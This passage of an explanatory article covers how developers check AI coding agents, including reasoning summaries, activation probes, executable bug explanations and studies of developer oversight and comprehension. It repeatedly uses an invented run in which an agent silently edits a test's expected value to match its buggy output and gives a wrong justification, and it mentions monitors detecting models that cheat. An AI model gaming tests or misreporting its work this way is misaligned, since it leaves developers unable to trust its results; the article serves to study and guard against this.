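In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic said it summarised reasoning to prevent misuse. Korbak and colleagues note that users who can see the raw text might report problems in it, but that a company might then train the reasoning to look harmless, which would make it less informative. They do not recommend either showing or hiding the raw text.

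A summary of the model's reasoning may omit something that influenced the model, either because the model never wrote it down or because the summariser left it out. Developers therefore can't use published faithfulness rates for raw reasoning to tell how often a summary would mention the cause of an edit. If the interface hides tool calls to save space, developers can expand them or read the log, but no interface setting will recover reasoning that the provider withholds.

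### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can check a model's stated reasoning by examining the computation behind it. They record the model's activations on many examples, some in which a hint changed the answer and some in which it didn't, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart from the activations. If the probe works on new examples, it can indicate that a hint influenced the answer even when the reasoning doesn't mention one. Young cites earlier probing work that searched a model's activations for information about whether an answer was correct when the stated reasoning contained no such information.

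Probes also have a weakness, because they can detect information that the model holds but didn't use. Korbak and colleagues think such methods need research breakthroughs before people can rely on them to oversee agents. They suggest using them to test monitors, by checking whether the words a monitor flags as important also stand out in the activations. OpenAI likewise treats monitors and these methods as complementary.

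Most developers cannot do this. Probing requires access to the model's activations, which someone running an open-weight model on their own machines can record, but a developer using Claude Code or Codex has to check the stated reasoning another way.

### Explanations that can be run

Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury took a different approach and built explanations of the bug instead of the model. Their tool, which they present in Kang, Ruan and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AutoCodeSherpa*, takes a bug report and the faulty program and produces three conditions:

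- The input condition describes the inputs that trigger the bug.
- The infection condition describes the wrong state inside the program, at a particular line.
- The output condition describes the visible symptom.

Every input that meets the input condition must lead to the symptom. This is written {I} P {O} in program verification, which means that if program P starts with an input satisfying I and finishes, its result satisfies O. The infection condition must hold at its line for every triggering input and no others.

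One of their examples is a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. A user had defined two functions, f and g, and wanted the numerical value of f(g(2)). SymPy should have returned 16 but gave back f(g(2)) unevaluated. AutoCodeSherpa goes through five steps:

1. An agent writes several inputs that should reproduce the bug, with the expected and actual results. Here it adds g(f(2)), which should give 8.
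2. The agent generalises them into a property-based test, which generates many inputs and checks the same statement for each. For SymPy, the statement is that f(g(x)) stays unevaluated for every integer x in a certain range.
3. The tool runs the test on the faulty program. If an input fails for an unrelated reason, the agent rewrites the test. If an input doesn't trigger the bug, the agent narrows the input condition.
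4. A second agent searches the code for the functions involved, and a third proposes infection conditions at particular lines. For SymPy, the condition is that the argument of a function is itself a function, which the faulty line can't handle.
5. The tool checks each infection condition by running the program. It rejects a condition that is false for a triggering input or true in an unrelated test, and the agent gets up to five attempts to improve it.

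Kang and colleagues tried this on 500 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. The tool produced a test for 433 of them. The input condition was correct in 85.7% of these tests and the output condition in 79.0%, and both were correct in 73.4%. The tool found infection conditions for 289 issues, and 79.7% of those conditions were correct.

Much of this accuracy came from running the explanations. Only 51.6% of GPT-5-mini's first tests were correct. The checks in step 3 led it to repair 83 faulty tests and discard 35 more, but it also broke 2 correct tests and discarded 9 others. A language model still decides whether a failure is related to the bug report, so the process isn't fully mechanical.

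The tests can also judge a proposed fix, which should leave them no bug to find. Kang and colleagues applied this to 396 fixes from another coding agent:

| | Incorrect fixes | Correct fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 105 | 19 |
| Accepted | 140 | 132 |

The better of two existing agents rejected 47 incorrect fixes, and the tool rejected more than twice as many. Its rejections were right about 85% of the time, so a rejection is a strong reason to look at the fix again. Fewer than half of the fixes it accepted were correct, so an acceptance shows only that the described symptom has gone.

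In 53 of the 140 incorrect fixes that got through, the test checked only that an error message had disappeared. In another 51, the bug report didn't fully describe the correct behaviour. The remaining 36 are more debatable, because the fix dealt with the reported bug but the project's developers had changed more than the report asked for.

An executable explanation can also point to the wrong part of the code. The web framework Django has two functions called `urlize`, one of which only calls the other. For a bug in the called function, AutoCodeSherpa produced conditions about the caller. The conditions matched the symptom but gave the developer no information about its cause.

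### Using the reasoning as a pointer

The midnight order in the sales report can be explained in the same way. The input condition is that an order is stamped exactly midnight, the infection condition is that the first day's list contains it, and the output condition is that both daily reports count it. Anyone can test this explanation by running the code. It doesn't establish why the agent wrote `<=`, but the developer can now repair the code and show that the repair worked.

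A sensible working rule is to use the agent's stated reasoning to decide where to look, and its actions and test results to establish what happened. OpenAI's finding that monitors do better with reasoning than with actions alone is consistent with this rule. In its coding evaluations, the reasoning helps the monitor predict whether the model cheated, but the researchers establish whether it did by measuring the result, and they score the monitor against that measurement.

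In the invented run, the agent's sentence "The expected count is out of date" helps the developer find the relevant test, although the sample orders in that test show the sentence is wrong. If the provider returns no reasoning, the developer loses that help but can still find the failing test in the log and the changed number in the diff.

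## How developers keep an agent's steps open to checking

A developer who opens the record only after a long run may face hundreds of actions and a diff too large to read closely. The developer's decisions before the run partly determine how hard the checking is. These include the size of the task, what the agent may do without asking, and which tests the result must pass.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about their work with agents. All used agents professionally at least once a week, 12 of them daily, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, though on separate teams. Confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part.

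Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers about what they did before, during and after a run, and identified four forms of oversight: control set beforehand, joint planning with the agent, monitoring during the run, and review afterward. Most earlier research had concentrated on monitoring and review, but these developers put much of their effort into work done before the agent starts.

### Setting limits and agreeing on a plan

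The simplest control is to restrict what the agent can do, as one engineering manager did with a deny list of things it must never delete. Another participant maintained a file in the repository that explains the project to the agent, and called it the most important asset they had. Others kept the default settings.

Several participants felt they had little control whatever they set up, because agents sometimes ignored instructions. A written instruction works only if the model follows it, whereas the agent program can enforce a ban on a command. One participant used an agent installed by another team and could not choose which model it ran.

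Joint planning means working out the approach with the agent before it changes any code. One participant had learned not to leave an agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Participants therefore drafted plans with the agent, questioned its choices, such as the use of two classes, and sometimes wrote the central piece of code themselves for the agent to build on.

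Developers find it hard to know how much detail to give the agent. One participant described asking for a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent adds T as a fixed stop, but the program needs a setting for how long to stop there. An experienced colleague might have guessed this. Spelling out every such requirement takes time, and participants couldn't tell in advance when explaining would take more time than the agent saved.

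Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) also saw a lot of planning when they watched developers at work. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, they observed 13 professionals for 45 minutes each on tasks the developers had chosen, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 others. All the participants had at least three years of professional experience, and the study ran from August to October 2025. "Vibe coding", the practice the title rejects, means trusting the agent's code without carefully reviewing it.

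Of the 13 participants, two were debugging and 11 were designing something new. All 11 either wrote the plan or shaped the agent's version of it. Two of the plans had 70 and 71 steps, but the participants using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. The median across all 13 participants was 1.8 steps per prompt. One participant described a new feature in numbered steps and ended the prompt with "Please do just step 1 now."

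In the survey, 28 responses described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan and 2 as unsuitable. For complex tasks, 3 described them as suitable and 16 as unsuitable. Huang and colleagues recruited respondents through AI-related projects on GitHub, so the respondents were probably keener on agents than most developers are, which makes their doubts about complex tasks more convincing than their general enthusiasm.

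Usage data also show that people keep control of the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). These percentages are approximate because a model read the sessions and judged who made each decision. Each prompt led to about ten actions. This is compatible with the 1.8 steps that Huang and colleagues counted, since one requested step can easily take ten searches, edits and test runs.

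### Splitting a task into parts that can be tested

The developers in the Microsoft study also broke large tasks into pieces that touched few files and that they could test separately. One explained that fixing a function's inputs and outputs in advance leaves the agent fewer decisions to get wrong.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants a weekly sales report with refunds subtracted, and the developer asks for the whole report in one prompt. The report shows a total of €5,040 instead of the correct €5,000. Even if the developer notices the error, it could be in how the code selects orders, subtracts refunds or adds up the days.

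Alternatively, the developer could ask for three functions, one at a time, and choose a test for each:

1. The first selects one day's orders. Given orders at 00:00, at 23:30 and at the following midnight, it must return only the first two.
2. The second calculates a day's total. Given sales of €50 and €20 and a refund of €20, it must return €50.
3. The third adds up a week. Given seven known daily totals, it must return their sum.

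If the agent again writes `<=` where it needs `<`, the first test fails before the other two functions exist, and the developer has only one function to search. The extra €40 came from an order at midnight on Wednesday, which the code had counted for two different days.

These invented but plausible times, in minutes, show the cost:

| Work | One request | Three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and writing prompts | 5 | 16 |
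| Waiting for the agent | 6 | 6 |
| Testing the pieces | 0 | 9 |
| Checking the whole report | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | 41 |

Splitting takes 20 minutes longer. Let *p* be the chance of an error that the separate tests would expose, and *T* the minutes the developer would otherwise spend tracing it. Splitting saves time on average only if

*p* × *T* > 20

If one such task in four contains an error of this kind, splitting the task saves time only if tracing the error would take more than 80 minutes, which it rarely would for a job this small. The better argument for splitting is that the developer might otherwise never notice the error, since €5,040 looks as reasonable as €5,000 to anyone who doesn't already know the answer.

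The final check stays in both columns because pieces that work separately can fail together, as those of the SQL database in SpecBench did.

### Watching the agent work

Developers in the Microsoft study rarely watched a run in progress. Most never sought out the agent's reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues hypothesize that splitting tasks had made watching less necessary. The developers had divided the work into pieces small enough that they could understand the intermediate outputs and test them afterward, so each run was short and mostly simple. One participant said a typical run took between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

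That estimate fits the usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), where the median turn (the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop) lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns were getting longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A quick glance, which may be enough to check a 45-second turn, will miss a lot in a 45-minute one.

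Participants who weren't watching closely noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that after half an hour to an hour in the same conversation, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. Attempts to correct it then often failed. Another described having to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again from the beginning, though some tools can resume a run from an earlier point.

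More recent survey answers suggest that watching has become common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They gave these reasons for intervening:

| Reason | Developers who gave it |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction | 65% |
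| It chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach | 54% |
| It changed more than the developer had asked | 51% |
| It was about to modify files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky or destructive command | 34% |

Sixty-five percent of the developers wanted the agent to stop and check with them before any change to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when the instructions were ambiguous. Those who had intervened over a misunderstood task were more likely to want a pause for ambiguous instructions (66%, against 40% of the others).

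Anthropic found that in real sessions, new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. These rates are compatible with the 57% because they count turns rather than people, and a developer can watch a whole run without finding a reason to stop it. The two sources agree fairly well on why developers interrupt. The most common reason in the usage data, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

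Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. About a third of those stops offered the user a choice between approaches. This gives developers a chance to correct the plan without watching every step, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. In the invented run, the agent edited the test without asking.

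### Approving individual actions

Many agent programs can ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. These prompts let a developer check an action before it takes effect, which matters most for actions that the final diff won't show, such as deleting data or reading a file of passwords.

Developers often approve an agent's actions without close review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions, but 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This habit was about as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) as among the rest (67%), and the difference was not statistically significant. It was more common among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents than among those who hadn't (70% against 43%). That association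 remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy use might have explained both the awareness and the habit.

Some of these approvals are sensible, since nobody needs to study a familiar, harmless command every time. It is more worrying that only 20% of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions, because the log is the most reliable part of the record.

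Usage records show even less resistance to permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The two rates aren't directly comparable as measures of care, because most commands are harmless and rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a revision. Still, the contrast fits what developers told the interviewers about where they put their effort.

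An approval rate alone can't show whether people would stop a bad command, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. During a coding session, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, so developers might be more careful on their own projects. But the decline suggests that people pay less attention after repeated prompts.

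An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for many Claude Code users from 14 August 2026, so it had an interest in the outcome. Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

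Anthropic's February data allow a more favourable interpretation of experienced users' behaviour. Newer users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each action to monitoring the run. That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

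Auto mode also addresses a different problem from the one that most often leads developers to intervene. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Changing a 3 to a 4 in a test file is none of these, so a check of this kind isn't designed to block it. A developer who turns off the permission prompts still has to check whether the agent understood the task.

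### Reviewing the result, and four shortcuts

Participants in the Microsoft study talked about review after the run more than any other form of oversight. How closely they reviewed depended on what the code was for. One participant approved every line in serious projects, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a demo prototype.

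Review was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. They also had to start again after each correction, since an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others. Participants saved time with four working assumptions, which Dhanorkar and colleagues call heuristics and regard as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through, but each shortcut would mislead in identifiable situations.

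The first is that the plan accurately represents what the agent did. One participant looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between. The plan is inaccurate when the agent does something outside it or skips a planned step, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found to be common. In the sales example, a plan to "correct the time condition and run the tests" would describe most of the run but omit the edit to the test. Comparing the plan with the list of changed files would at least reveal that edit.

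Developers also relied on passing tests to show that the code was correct. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the specification captured everything the designer wanted, nobody would need to look at the code. The researchers say developers treated passing tests as a "guarantee", but this overstates what some participants believed, because several pointed out that the method depends on the quality of the tests. Tests can pass on incorrect code if they omit a requirement or if the agent can change them. One participant agreed on the test cases before the agent started, but this helps only if the developer also checks that they haven't changed.

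A third shortcut was to skim the agent's outputs, explanations and summaries for anything that looked wrong. One participant skimmed each function's name and inputs to see whether the function was needed, then checked that the agent's work matched its stated reasons. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through a large change. Skimming can find a missing file or an unnecessary function, but it is poorly suited to finding a one-character error. Matching the work to the reasons would also have missed the error in step 4 of the invented run, where the explanation itself was wrong. Developers would also need to check the agent's diagram against the code, since the diagram could be wrong too.

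Participants tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One said they usually had to accept its use of an unfamiliar library. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". Developers are least able to notice mistakes in these cases, so seeing no problems is very weak evidence that the code is correct.

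One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when they agreed. If each agent is wrong one time in ten and their errors are independent, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. But if the prompt omits which day a midnight order belongs to, both agents can make the same mistake, and then their agreement is almost no reason to trust the answer more.

The professionals whom Huang and colleagues observed set a better example for unfamiliar work. Nine of the 13 were working within their expertise on code the agent had written, and they carefully reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read its code, so the claim that professionals "don't vibe" is slightly too simple. But these three still monitored the agent's decisions and the program's behavior. Two refused to let the agent install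 additional packages, and the third used a debugger to find faulty code. One of the three also went through the agent's 70-step plan before any coding began, to make sure they could test each proposed part.

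## Understanding code one did not write

A developer reviewing an agent's code has to learn by reading what they would already know if they had written it. It is hard to tell when they have understood the code, because feeling that they understand it is poor evidence that they do. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) imagines a museum visitor who looks at a printed program for half a minute, sees some patterns in the text and says he understands it. A programmer would doubt him but might struggle to say what he had missed.

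Researchers have for decades studied how people understand programs without agreeing on a definition of understanding. Wyrich complains that the word usually means whatever an experiment's tasks happen to measure.

### What a reader needs to know

Most of the theories in Wyrich's history of the field date from the late 1970s and the 1980s. Brooks argued that a reader starts with a guess about what the program does, looks for cues such as function names, and corrects the guess when the code contradicts it. Shneiderman and Mayer described readers working in the opposite direction, recognising what a few lines do together and combining these pieces into larger ones. Letovsky, who studied video recordings of six professionals adding a feature to a program, thought readers switch between these two approaches depending on the cues they find.

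Letovsky also wrote that a reader should end up knowing the program's goals, its actions and data, and how the actions achieve the goals. In the sales example, the goal is that every order appears in exactly one daily report. The code selects the orders between two midnights, and the `<` connects this action to the goal by leaving an order at the second midnight for the next day's report. Someone writing that line has to choose between `<` and `<=`, which gives them at least an occasion to think about the connection, while a reviewer can approve the line without thinking about it.

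Littman and colleagues distinguished knowing what each part of a program does from knowing how the parts affect one another when the program runs. In their experiment, programmers who traced data through the whole program before changing it learned how the parts interacted, and they made the requested change more successfully than those who read only the parts that seemed relevant. A reader of the agent's faulty version, which has `<=` in place of `<`, could know that the function selects one day's orders without realising that calling it for two consecutive days can return the same order twice.

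### How researchers measure it

Nobody can observe understanding directly, so researchers give people tasks that should require it. The table below applies four common tasks to the sales report. The last column shows how someone might succeed at each without understanding much.

| Task | Example | Another way to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the program's parts | Pick out the functions it contains | Remember typing the names |
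| Trace its behaviour | List which of the four sample orders it selects | Follow each line mechanically |
| Predict the effect of a change | Say what happens if `<` becomes `<=` | Know the programming language well |
| Extend it | Subtract refunds from each day's total | Build on code that is already well organised |

The choice of task matters because, according to Wyrich, the few studies that have compared common measures of comprehension mostly found that the measures don't correlate.

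The older experiments also have little to do with a developer's situation after an agent has finished its work. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviewed 95 of them, published between 1979 and 2019. The median experiment had 34 participants, and just over half used only students. Only one required participants to work with code they had written themselves. None examined the effects of understanding, such as whether people who understand a program better later maintain it better.

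### An experiment with a coding agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026) tested how well people understand a program that an agent has just written for them. The study recruited computer science students with an average of 5.4 years of coding experience from two American colleges, and analysed the results of 54 of them. Each student had 50 minutes to build zic-zac-zoe, a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a whole row or column.

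The researchers randomly assigned each student either a coding agent or a chatbot, both using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly, summarised what it had done and showed the changes for the student to accept or reject. The chatbot couldn't see the student's code and gave only short, generic snippets, so students using it had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets.

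Afterward, the students answered 12 questions about their own programs. They couldn't see their code, apart from any snippet that a question displayed. Another language model had written the questions from each student's files, and the researchers checked samples of them. There were three questions of each of four types:

- Choose which names of functions or page elements appear in the program.
- Choose which of two snippets that do the same thing is the one in the program.
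- Identify the purpose of a displayed piece of code.
- Predict what would happen if that piece of code changed in a particular way.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the restricted chatbot for this, including those who had started with the agent.

The agent group built more accurate websites and finished sooner, but it did worse on three of the four types of question. In the table, Cohen's *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect.

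| Question type | Agent group | Chatbot group | Cohen's *d* | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names in the program | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.59 | 0.035 |
| Own snippet | 59.3% | 96.0% | 1.87 | below 0.001 |
| Purpose of the code | 63.0% | 86.0% | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| Effect of a change | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.03 | 0.916 |

The unweighted average of the four rows is about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. The gap was widest for JavaScript, which contains the game's logic. The agent group scored 64.2% there and the chatbot group scored 95.1%.

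The largest effect, on recognising which of two snippets came from one's own code, is the least worrying. The agent group scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, but people naturally remember what they have typed, and a developer can look up which of two equivalent loops is in the file. Not knowing what a function is for is a more serious problem, so the agent group's 63% on those questions is more concerning.

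The result on predicting the effect of a change deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because reviewers have to make similar predictions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that the agent group understood how the website behaved without understanding its code. The first explanation isn't very convincing, because both groups got a quarter of the answers wrong. The questions may instead have tested general knowledge of web programming. One question was what happens if an element's name changes in the page but not in the script that looks it up. Someone who had never seen the website could answer that from the snippet.

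### Finishing the task and understanding the code

Before the main task, the students took a 12-question quiz on web programming. Balepur and colleagues used the quiz scores to ask whether prior skill still matters when an agent writes the code. They fitted this equation separately for the accuracy of the first website, for comprehension and for the accuracy of the extension:

score = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × background + β₃ ×

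The group variable is 0 for students with the agent and 1 for students with the chatbot. The last term is therefore zero for the agent group, and the score rises by β₂ for each unit of background skill, compared with β₂ + β₃ for the chatbot group.

Students with better quiz scores built more accurate websites with the chatbot, but not with the agent, because almost everyone who had the agent did well. In both groups, students with better quiz scores also understood the code better. Two students could therefore use the agent to build equally good websites even if one understood the code much better, and a teacher or manager couldn't tell which one from the websites.

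When the researchers added the accuracy of the first website to the equation for comprehension, the share of variation the equation explained rose only from 40% to 42%. Students who had completed more of the task didn't understand their code noticeably better, so neither outcome can be used to measure the other. The result also makes it less likely that the chatbot group scored higher only because unfinished websites led to easier questions.

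On the extension, the two groups did about equally well, which looks like good news for the agent. But Balepur and colleagues found two opposing effects behind it, using a statistical model that splits the agent's overall effect into separate routes:

| Route | Effect of having used the agent on the extension score |
|---|---|
| A more accurate website to start from | +17.7 points |
| Lower comprehension | −20.4 points |
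| Everything else | +6.5 points |
| Total | +3.8 points |

Students from the agent group started with a better program but knew less about it. The model is plausible but weaker evidence than the comparison of comprehension scores, because the researchers randomly assigned the tools, not the level of understanding. A student who paid closer attention might have done better on both the questions and the extension for that reason alone. The 95% confidence interval for the total is also −16.3 to +23.9 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a substantial advantage for either group.

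*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar downside for people learning a new programming library. But learning a skill differs from understanding one's own program, since even a skilled developer can accept code without understanding it.

### Habits that went with low comprehension

Balepur and colleagues also looked at how the 27 students with the agent used it. A student who used it in several ways appears in several rows.

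| What the student did at least once | Students | Comprehension | Background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompts* | | | |
| Copied the wording of the task | 25 | 65.4% | 66.8% |
| Asked the agent to explain the code | 6 | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| Reported a bug for the agent to fix | 5 | 69.2% | 66.2% |
| Described the change in terms of the code | 9 | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| *Review* | | | |
| Sent another prompt, which accepted the changes automatically | 6 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
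| Edited or rejected the agent's changes | 15 | 66.1% | 68.2% |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 66.4% | 66.9% |
| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 77.7% | 71.4% |

These are associations in small groups, and Balepur and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. Students who accepted each file separately also knew more to begin with, though the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for quiz scores. Someone who already understands the code can also more easily write a prompt such as "Broadcast statusMessage to a p tag", so such prompts may result from understanding rather than cause it.

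The researchers write that students who copied the task's wording had the lowest comprehension, but in their figures the six who asked for explanations scored slightly lower. Perhaps those students asked because they were already confused. The experiment does not support the idea that asking an agent for an explanation is enough to understand its code.

Students whose JavaScript was shorter and had a smaller proportion of comments also scored higher. But several students said that comments had helped them see where to add the new features, so this result alone doesn't justify having agents stop writing comments. One of these students added that not having fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything. Length may explain part of the gap between the two groups, since the agent group had about 125 lines of JavaScript to remember and the chatbot group had 83.

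### How far the result carries

Professionals working on a product they will have to maintain might do better than these students. The students worked on a small game they would never need again, and Balepur and colleagues didn't tell them that they would later have to answer questions or extend the code. Only 16% said they had expected to extend it. One student said of working with the agent, "I didn't have to think at all."

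GPT-4.1 is also much less capable than the models developers use now. A better agent would probably write a better website, but its users might not read the code more carefully, and they might read it less if it nearly always worked. The experiment can't show which would happen, and it covers only one project.

No group worked without AI, because the researchers thought they couldn't reliably prevent students from using it. The experiment therefore compares an agent with a chatbot designed to refuse most of the work. An ordinary chatbot, which will write the whole game when asked, might have produced results much closer to the agent's.

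The students had some idea of what they had missed. Across both groups, those who rated their understanding lower also tended to score lower. Students who had used the agent still preferred it for new tasks.

### The effort of checking

Reading unfamiliar code takes effort, which may be why people avoid it. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure verification load, their term for the effort of checking and repairing AI-generated code. According to an online review of their paper, 60 participants did three Python tasks under conditions that included no AI and three kinds of AI assistant. All three assistants used the same model, so any difference between them came from how people worked with the assistant.

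Fan and colleagues calculated verification load from recorded behaviour, including failures, time before the code first compiled, amount of rewriting and pauses. AI help made the work faster, more accurate and less demanding, but stress and fatigue still rose from task to task, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise. The measure is indirect, since a pause could mean careful checking or a wandering mind. The assistants had no access to a code repository or tools, so the study doesn't show how tiring it is to check an agent that changes ten files at once.

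In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) had 24 developers work on existing code with either GitHub Copilot's agent or its question-and-answer assistant. The agent cut the average time by 61.7% and the workload developers reported by 57.4%, but their code wasn't significantly more correct. Developers using the agent also shifted from active collaboration to passive supervision. A questionnaire about effort can't show whether a low workload score means that the work needed little checking or that developers didn't check it much.

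Even so, some practitioners find the supervision tiring. O'Reilly's *burnout and cognitive debt* reports the programmer Steve Yegge's advice to work with agents for no more than four or five hours a day. This advice reflects one person's experience, and nobody has established such a limit by experiment.

### Which later tasks need understanding

One student with the chatbot asked why they should learn all this when the AI could build it. The question is fair because programmers have never understood everything they use. Long before coding agents existed, Koenemann and Robertson found that programmers read mainly what their current goal requires. Balepur and colleagues accept that finishing quickly may be enough for a personal project made for fun. How much a developer needs to understand depends on what they will have to do with the code later.

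Extending the code takes less understanding if an agent is available to do it. The students had to extend it without one, which is unusual at work but happens during an outage or on confidential projects. Even with an agent, someone has to notice when a new feature conflicts with an old one. For the weekly sales report, that means knowing that neighbouring days must not share an order.

Debugging depends on understanding both what a program does and what the problem requires. Gilmore, whose work Wyrich also describes, put the comparison between the two at the centre of debugging. An agent can do much of the work of finding out what the program does by searching the code and trying repairs. But it can only guess at an unwritten requirement, such as the shop's rule about midnight orders, so the developer has to supply it.

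Answering for the code is the hardest of these to hand over. If the shop's accountant asks why two daily reports include the same order, the developer can ask the agent to explain, but then has to judge whether the explanation is right. This is why one participant in the Microsoft interviews approved every line in serious projects. No experiment described here measured how well people explain or defend an agent's code to someone else, but the students' poor scores on the purpose of their own functions suggest that many of them would have struggled to do so.

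The developer responsible for the sales report needs to know that a midnight order belongs to the next day and which line applies that rule. They should also be able to predict, before running anything, that changing `<` to `<=` will raise the count for the four sample orders from 3 to 4. They can do this without remembering which of two equivalent loops the report uses, the kind of memory that produced the largest difference in the experiment.

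## Validating a step with evidence that could expose an error

A developer who knows that a midnight order belongs to the next day still has to find out whether the agent's code applies that rule. They can run a check, but it supports the step only if it would probably have given a different result had the step been wrong. Many checks would pass whether the code was right or wrong, and the developer learns nothing when one of those passes.

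The idea goes back to Karl Popper's philosophy of science. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls it severity in *Severe Testing* (2025) and sets two conditions for data to support a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and if the claim were false, there must be a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well. For code, this means that the test passes and would probably have failed if the step had been wrong. Mayo notes that sincerely trying to find flaws isn't enough to meet the second condition.

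Some Bayesian statisticians reject part of this account. They hold that evidence depends only on how probable the observed result is under each hypothesis, not on other results the test might have given. Developers don't need to settle that dispute, because on either view a pass can't help them choose between right and wrong code if both were certain to pass.

The edited test in the invented run, which expects a count of 4, completely fails the second condition because its expected value comes from the program's own output. Such a test will pass whatever that output is.

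### A refund that the check never included

The same thing can happen without anyone editing a test. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave programmers a billing task in which a function adds up each member's approved charges, subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges. The agent's version contained a planted error: it ignored refunds too. With some invented amounts, three possible checks look like this:

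| Entries for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, cancelled charge of 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Approved charge of 50, refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the last check exposes the error. The second is a good test of the cancellation rule, and it looks sensible because the requirements mention cancellations and an agent could easily get them wrong, but it doesn't test the refund rule. Whether a check is severe therefore depends on the particular error, so a developer needs some idea of what might be wrong before choosing one.

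More checks of the wrong kind don't help much. Suppose the developer compares the program's totals with the known balances of real members, and 2% of members have had a refund. The chance that a random sample of *n* members includes at least one refund is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This gives 33% for 20 members and 87% for 100. One invented member with both a charge and a refund exposes the error every time.

### What 36 programmers did about silent defects

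Dissanayake and colleagues wanted to know how people check an agent's work when nothing looks wrong. Their 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and all knew at least basic Python. Each did two rounds of three short tasks. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function directly into the participant's file. Each round had one task with correct code, one with a silent defect and one with code that visibly failed.

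Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the requirements. Before handing in a task, they had to pass a set of checks whose contents they couldn't see. These checks didn't catch the silent defects. Participants had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality, so passing them wasn't enough.

The researchers have outcomes for 71 of the 72 silent-defect tasks, and participants resolved 28 of them (39%). To find out where the others went wrong, the researchers traced each task through four stages:

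| Stage | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All silent-defect tasks | 71 | |
| The participant checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 | 56.3% |
| The check produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 87.5% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 85.7% |
| The participant resolved it | 26 | 86.7% |

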